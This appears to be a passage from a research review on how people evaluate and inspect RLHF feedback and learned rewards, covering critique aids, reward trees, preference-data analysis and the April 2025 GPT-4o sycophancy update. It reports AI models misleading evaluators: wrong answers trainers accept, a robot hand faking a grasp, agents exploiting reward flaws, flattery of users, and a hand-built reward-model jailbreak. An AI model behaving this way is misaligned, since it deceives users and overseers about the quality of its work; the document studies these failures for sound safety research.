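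The measurement of the evaluators still holds. People who had the full text and three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained models. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such models, especially because Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

### Written critiques

Someone who can't find an error unaided may still be able to confirm one that a second model points out. This critique addresses only the answer, not how the first model works or what it will learn from the trainer's choice, so it can help only when the trainer misreads the first model's behaviour.

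In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked people to list the faults in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. To test with known faults, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers working alone found this flaw 27% of the time, while those with critiques found it 45% of the time and took only slightly longer.

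The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the summaries. Readers without critiques found a fault in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while readers with critiques found a fault in 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

Some of the extra complaints were invalid. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 73% of complaints from unaided readers and 71% of those from aided readers to be valid. Because aided readers complained more, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If these figures cover the same complaints, invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

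Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, as is usual in RLHF, but found this task more difficult to work with. They also found that their models could detect flaws that the models did not describe, and that larger models did not clearly close this gap. A trainer therefore can't conclude that an answer is sound because a model offers no serious criticism of it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF as follows:

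1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where a serious bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the critic to score well on it.
4. When CriticGPT reviewed code, a search procedure generated 28 possible critiques and chose among them by predicted quality and length.

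For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code themselves, taking about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. The inserted bugs were harder to find than the natural bugs that ChatGPT makes by itself. On natural bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

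CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more spurious ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for RLHF. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques. However, the edited reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's and contained more spurious complaints than unaided reviews.

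McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a critique simply because they were shown it.

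Neither team trained a new language model on the aided judgements to see whether the model improved. McAleese and colleagues give cost as the reason, and warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the feedback. Both sets of critics are old, and the code that CriticGPT reviewed was short, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often current models would catch errors in the large projects they now work on.

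### Splitting answers into claims

An aid can also rearrange an answer without criticising it. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims, each with one piece of information. For example, a sentence saying that an actor wrote and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. Other software estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and the original text stays on the screen.

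Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated trainers, using a language model to score answers or claims. They turned the scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how consistently the trainer follows the scores. If one answer scores 0.8 and the other 0.5, a trainer with β = 2 picks the better one 65% of the time, and a trainer with β = 10 picks it 95% of the time. When β was below 2, every version of the splitting method did better than using whole answers, but the benefit levelled off when β was above 3. This suggested that splitting would help unreliable trainers most.

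Each of 160 participants judged five pairs of answers with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. They were right 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, a difference of 4.7 points (p = 0.029). They took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with the new interface. When Shi and colleagues left out responses in which people said they were completely certain, the difference rose to 6.4 points. But people reported their certainty after using the interface, so the interface could have affected which responses remained.

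A participant's choice counted as right if it agreed with the label in HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers who had compared whole answers without this aid. If the interface helped a participant notice a false claim that the crowdworker had missed, the study could count the better choice as an error. The interface could also have improved agreement by drawing participants towards whatever the crowdworkers had found relevant. The team removed conversations that needed specialist knowledge, so the experiment leaves out many of the answers that are hardest to check.

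Splitting an answer into claims might weaken the effect of a confident tone, though Shi and colleagues did not test this. It also removes information that trainers sometimes need, and they say the design is unsuitable for judging the tone, style or coherence of a whole text. Several participants found it useful for complicated questions but distracting for simple ones, where they could leave the claims hidden.

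### Judging answers by their consequences

People can't properly judge some advice when they receive it. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a cheap laptop will run their design software, and the customer approves the answer. A week later the software won't start, but the approval is already in the training data.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what would happen after the advice and showing the result to evaluators before they give feedback, so that they don't have to wait for the real outcome. In the laptop example, the evaluator would see the software fail before rating the answer. Unlike a critique, the method presents an outcome and leaves the evaluator to decide what it implies about the advice.

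The experiments tested a chatbot consultant on three tasks, using both people and simulations. Training with simulated outcomes served users' interests significantly better than RLHF based on immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. There was also some evidence that the benefit carried over between tasks. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

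Hindsight can also make good advice look bad, because a sound recommendation sometimes turns out badly by chance. An evaluator who sees only one simulated outcome may reward luck, so they would need to see several or be told how likely each one is. The simulation must also be accurate. If it is based on the same false assumption about the laptop as the chatbot's advice, the evaluator will see the software start and approve the advice with more confidence than before.

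### Whether the trainer or the aid is judging

All of these aids depend on models, so better feedback doesn't prove that trainers understood more. Suppose people judge 60% of answers correctly on their own, and an aid's verdict is correct 80% of the time. A trainer who copies the aid improves from 60% to 80% without learning anything about the answers. A trainer who accepts 95% of its correct verdicts and overrules 70% of its wrong ones reaches 90% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7). To tell these trainers apart, an experiment has to measure the accuracy of the aid alone, people alone, and people with the aid, and report separately what people do when the aid is wrong.

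McAleese and colleagues came closest to this, because they measured the critic, the contractors and the two together. At the same level of thoroughness, the combined reviews had fewer spurious complaints than the critic alone could achieve by adjusting the length of its reviews. This suggests that contractors used some judgment in deleting comments. But they seldom added any, so they may have stopped looking for bugs themselves. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often contractors catch the bugs that the critic missed when they have its review and when they work unaided.

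Copying is harder to rule out in the summary experiment. People edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, although a good critique may need no editing. A more useful test would compare how often they adopted valid and invalid critiques. Saunders and colleagues published both the critiques they showed people and the ones people used, so independent judges could still rate those left out.

The claim-splitting interface influences what people read, even though it doesn't recommend an answer. To test how much they depend on it, an experimenter could plant a serious factual error and print that claim in pale grey. If people missed the error more often than in plain text, they would be relying on the software's shading to judge which claims matter. The test needs answers with known errors because agreement with earlier preferences can't show who noticed a false claim.

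To test simulated consequences, the experimenter could show some evaluators a wrong outcome and compare their judgements with what happens to real users. The same people could also judge new advice without a simulation. Those who had learned why certain advice fails should do better than before, while those who had only lowered their ratings when the simulation showed a failure would probably return to their earlier level. An aid that helped people judge one answer could still be worthwhile, even if it taught them nothing lasting.

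If an aid is more accurate than the trainer, copying its judgements produces better labels. That supports using a model as the judge, but not Retzlaff and colleagues' claim that people teach better when they understand more. A trainer who copies the aid may also miss errors that the aid shares with the model being trained. In the summary experiment, the critiques came from the same model that had written some of the summaries, and CriticGPT and the research versions of ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model.

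An aid that performs well in a single experiment may fail once a model trains against it, because training favours any error that both the aid and the trainer miss. Wen and colleagues' comparison of approval with correctness could test for this. Researchers would train one model on aided judgements and another on unaided ones, give both models and their reward models the information they need, and check the models' answers against known ones. If aided trainers' approval rose much faster than correctness, the model would have learned to make errors that both the trainer and the aid miss.

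## What inspection of learned rewards and deployed systems has found

Critiques, lists of claims and simulated outcomes help people evaluate an answer, but they don't show what reward the system has learned from people's judgements. For example, they would not reveal that a reward model rewards the brightness near a window instead of progress towards the door beside it.

One way to find such errors is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) objects that developers must then complete the whole training process before they can tell whether the reward matches what people wanted. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that a bad result could mean either that the reward is wrong or that the agent failed to learn a good policy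 for it. They also expect a reward to be easier to understand than a policy, much as a visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend heading to the airport will arrive there without knowing which turns the friend will take.

### Rewards that people can read

A *reward tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation, such as "is the robot within two tiles of the door?" Each path through the questions ends in a *leaf*, which has a single reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fit such trees to people's comparisons as follows:

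1. They estimate a score for each whole attempt from the comparisons it won and lost.
2. They divide that score equally among the steps of the attempt.
3. They set the reward of each leaf to the average share of all the steps that fall in it.
4. They add questions that separate high shares from low ones, then remove questions that don't improve the predictions enough to justify a larger tree.

Suppose two ten-step attempts score 10 and −10, so each step is worth 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The better attempt spends six steps near the door and the worse one spends two. The leaf for "near the door" gets a reward of (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, and the leaf for everywhere else gets (4 − 8) / 12, or about −0.33. Because every step gets an equal share of its attempt's score, anything that good attempts have in common earns reward, whether or not it helped.

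Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people on four simulated tasks, about 600 per task, and used them to learn reward trees. Agents trained on these trees learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum almost as well as agents whose trees came from a simulated trainer. Problems arose in the other two tasks, and inspecting the trees helped to identify the causes.

In one of them, RoboCar, a car has to drive to a randomly placed goal. The tree gave the highest reward for being very close to the goal and a smaller one for being fairly close, as it should. Farther away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead from its starting position. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for pointing more than about 120° away from the goal. The trained car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. Both kinds of attempt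 ranked in the top 10% by the learned reward, so a graph of rising reward would not have revealed the problem.

No participant had asked for a corridor. The car always starts facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving forward. Bewley and Lecue conclude that the tree rewarded something that often accompanied success rather than success itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because when a simulated trainer judged attempts from the same recordings, the resulting tree produced a car that performed as well as the one in the recordings. The imbalance may have caused problems only when combined with people's less consistent answers.

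They suggest rebalancing the recordings or collecting comparisons during training, but they did not retrain RoboCar with human feedback to test either remedy. They tested something close to the second remedy on two other tasks, a spacecraft landing and a maze, with a single human trainer. In the first landing run, feedback stopped after 100 attempts. The tree rewarded the spacecraft for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. The second run spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree rewarded slow descent and penalised fast descent, and the landings became much softer. Results on the maze task improved in the same way.

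These are single runs, and the trainer may have improved with practice. Still, they are consistent with Christiano and colleagues' finding that comparisons made throughout training stop agents from exploiting flaws in a reward. In both cases people made the correction by judging new behaviour, which they could have done without reading a tree.

### What a readable reward costs

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) measured how much performance a developer loses by using a tree. Their agents flew a simulated fast jet in three tasks: following a straight path behind another jet, chasing a jet that moved erratically, and approaching a runway. A simulated trainer made 1,000 comparisons for each agent, and the team repeated each experiment ten times.

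They report how much lower an agent scores when trained on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of how much lower it would score by acting at random. For example, if an agent scores −100 when trained on the true reward, −160 when trained on a tree's reward and −600 when acting at random, the loss is 60 out of 500, or 0.12. The table shows the median losses. The older trees use Bewley and Lecue's way of choosing questions, while the newer ones choose each question to get as many comparisons right as possible.

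| Task | Neural network | Newer tree | Older tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative number means the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward provided more helpful guidance along the way. Agents trained with the newer trees did 4 to 12 percentage points worse than those trained with the neural network. On two of the tasks, the trees predicted the trainer's comparisons more accurately than the network did, but the resulting pilots were still slightly worse. Accuracy on comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to how well an agent will behave.

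Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. It had correctly learned a heavy penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. They traced this penalty to 49 comparisons in which one jet had dropped below 50 and the other had stayed just above it. The trainer had chosen the higher jet every time. As far as the researchers know, no comparable method exists for getting such a compact explanation from a neural network.

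The tree also contained mistakes. The true reward favoured a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward to a jet that was very far away, based on a single moment in one good flight. Even so, the agent trained on this tree did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, so an inspector could have spent a long time correcting errors that did no harm.

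Trees also need inputs that people can name. Engineers chose the 30 features for the jets, such as altitude and roll, but nobody has a comparable list for everything that matters in a chatbot's answer. In both studies the researchers read the trees themselves, so neither tested whether a trainer who saw one would give better feedback. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites the loss in performance as a reason to leave the reward model as it is and explain it afterwards.

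### Testing a reward model from outside

Michaud and colleagues did this with neural networks that predicted reward from images. In their simplest task, an agent moves around a small grid and receives a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The network receives images from before and after each move. To calculate the reward correctly, it has to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

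A saliency map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the second image, so it could not be following the correct rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible. This rule works in ordinary play because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. The researchers tested this guess with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward of about 1 instead of 0. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the prediction was strongly negative.

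This is better evidence than a saliency map alone, because the map narrowed down the possible explanations and the handmade images could then have proved the chosen one wrong.

The wrong rule did little damage in a grid with two goals. The network's predictions were slightly negative when the agent was away from both goals and about 0 when it covered one, so covering a goal was still the best thing to do. Agents trained on these predictions did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased all the goals, because the agent would learn to go to it.

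The same difficulty appears on a larger scale in two Atari games. In Breakout, where the score changes one step too late to be useful, the network mainly responded to the ball, which is sensible. In Seaquest, it mainly responded to the score on the screen, because the score changes as soon as the player earns a point. Hiding the score left the predictions for Breakout unchanged and made those for Seaquest much noisier, as the maps had suggested. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents both with the score shown and with it hidden.

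| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score in Seaquest narrowed the gap between the two kinds of agent, when it should have widened the gap if the reward had depended critically on the score. Breakout, where the network seemed to respond to the right thing, did no better than Seaquest. The agents' scores come without margins of error, but they are no evidence that the maps could predict which reward would train a better player. A saliency map marks every input that changes the predicted reward, while an agent's policy depends on which outcomes get more reward than others. Doubling every reward, for example, changes all the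 predictions but not the best policy.

Michaud and colleagues fitted these networks to the true reward, using recordings of an expert agent, so human error did not cause the faults. Even perfectly accurate feedback could therefore produce them. To prevent them, someone would have to show the system a situation in which the right and wrong rules give different results.

Researchers have also begun to probe reward models for language. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines one with seven billion parameters. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts a model's internal numbers into a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The researchers found the features that raised or lowered the reward most and used them to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. Like the handmade grids, this answer tests whether a feature affects the reward.

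### Putting a dataset's preferences into words

A developer can look for unwanted lessons even earlier, in the comparisons themselves. The difficulty is that a dataset may contain tens of thousands of long answers, with no record of why anyone chose one over another. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, summarise such a dataset as a short list of principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses them to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and work back to the principles:

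1. A language model reads each pair of answers, together with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset. For every pair, the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
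5. The method discards principles that rarely apply or predict people's choices badly, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

To look for biases, the team generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. One principle, selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", applied to 97.1% of the 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and matched people's choices in 57.1% of those. It therefore made roughly 2,840 correct predictions and 2,130 incorrect ones, a surplus of about 700. A preference for numbered lists was more accurate, at 62.3%, but applied to fewer than half of the comparisons, so its surplus was only about 570. A weak bias that affects nearly every comparison can therefore influence a dataset more than a stronger one that applies less often.

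Probably no one meant to reward answers for being too long, but Findeis and colleagues warn that their method can't show why people made their choices. People may have preferred longer answers because they contained more useful information, and different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. The principles still matter to a developer, because a reward model can learn to reward length even if people never chose answers for their length.

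The method also loses some accuracy, and Findeis and colleagues recommend an ordinary reward model where accuracy is critical. On ordinary preferences, a language model with a list of principles did about as well as the same model without one, so it was unclear whether the principles added anything. The team therefore reversed all the choices in a dataset, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. With principles drawn from just 65 of these reversed comparisons, GPT-4o predicted 66% of new ones correctly, compared with 27% without principles, so the lists clearly conveyed something about the data.

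In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find 32 ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. A language model then describes each difference in words, but isn't asked to guess people's reasons for their choices. Finally, they calculate how each difference relates to those choices, after allowing for length. The table gives a few of their results.

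| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
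| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and the HH-RLHF annotators want nearly opposite things from a chatbot that receives a dangerous request, so a developer who combines the two datasets may train a model on contradictory feedback. The effect of confidence also varies between datasets. Hosking and colleagues' experiments suggested that an assertive style makes people overlook errors, and Reddit users favour definitive answers by 8 points, but in PRISM answers that assert definite opinions lose 8 points.

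Starting with the differences between answers also shows what can't be learned from a dataset. If both answers in every pair express the same values, no number of votes will show which values people prefer. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's answers mostly differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the developers generated the answers.

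The readable features are less accurate than an ordinary reward model. Movva and colleagues measure accuracy by how often a method scores a case in which a particular answer won above one in which it lost, so guessing would score 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from a language model averaged 0.766. With about four active features per pair of answers, the features capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. These figures exclude questions with objectively correct answers, for which the method is poorly suited.

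Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues caution, as Findeis and colleagues do, that these features predict choices but may not have caused them.

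Correcting the data did help in one case. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusals, safety on RewardBench 2 improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This is the clearest evidence that inspecting feedback can improve what a system learns from it. But RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the corrected reward would behave.

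The relabelling also overruled the voters. Someone who asks for a violent story and votes against a refusal has probably understood both answers. An explanation of the reward model might not change that vote, because the voter and the developer want different things. Some votes against refusals are also right, for example when the request was harmless, so a developer who reversed every vote against a refusal would train an overcautious model.

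*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar pattern using another method, which gives each trait a positive score if annotators favour it. Politeness scores 0.14 and 0.15 in two datasets but only 0.01 in data from chatbot arenas, where votes also do almost nothing to encourage less harmful answers. Longer answers have positive scores in all three. The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the results for arena votes are an artefact of one of them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) studies the preference models fitted to such datasets, and aims to let people read and edit a model's inferences in plain language.

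### A robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

Watching what a trained system does has also shown people that it learned the wrong thing. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of work by Christiano and colleagues describes a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The trainers watched through a single camera, and they approved when the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

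The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help trainers judge depth. This solved the problem without explaining the policy or the reward model, though the announcement gives no figures comparing training with and without the lines. Inspecting the reward model might not have helped, because it had learned to reward what trainers approved of, and an inspector who saw the same pictures could have made the same mistake. To expose the fault, the inspector would have needed to test the reward model with a hand in front of the ball but not touching it.

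### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honest or useful advice. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and the more detailed *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025).

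OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

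An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal never changes. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the users' ratings imply scores of 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. A user who presses thumbs-up can't see these weights, and probably means only that they liked the answer.

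OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But such a trial relies on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

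These posts can't establish how much the ratings contributed. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment. It also had a reputation to protect, although it volunteered unflattering details. The controlled experiments in which people judged language models make it plausible that training on approval would have this effect, but they can't show that it caused this incident.

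Analyzing the ratings before training might have shown whether users rewarded agreement, but the analysis would also have had to consider who was rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy to preference data by examining 41,787 examples in which users made claims. Compared with HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena contained more invalid claims and a much larger share of users who showed little openness. If such a user rejects a correction, the vote may reflect the user's belief more than the quality of the answer. Even so, analyzing the ratings alone could not have predicted how the new signal would combine with the others.

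OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying new models early. The new tests can catch sycophancy if it returns, but OpenAI will have to rely more on impressions like those of the testers it overruled in April to find faults that nobody has yet thought to measure.
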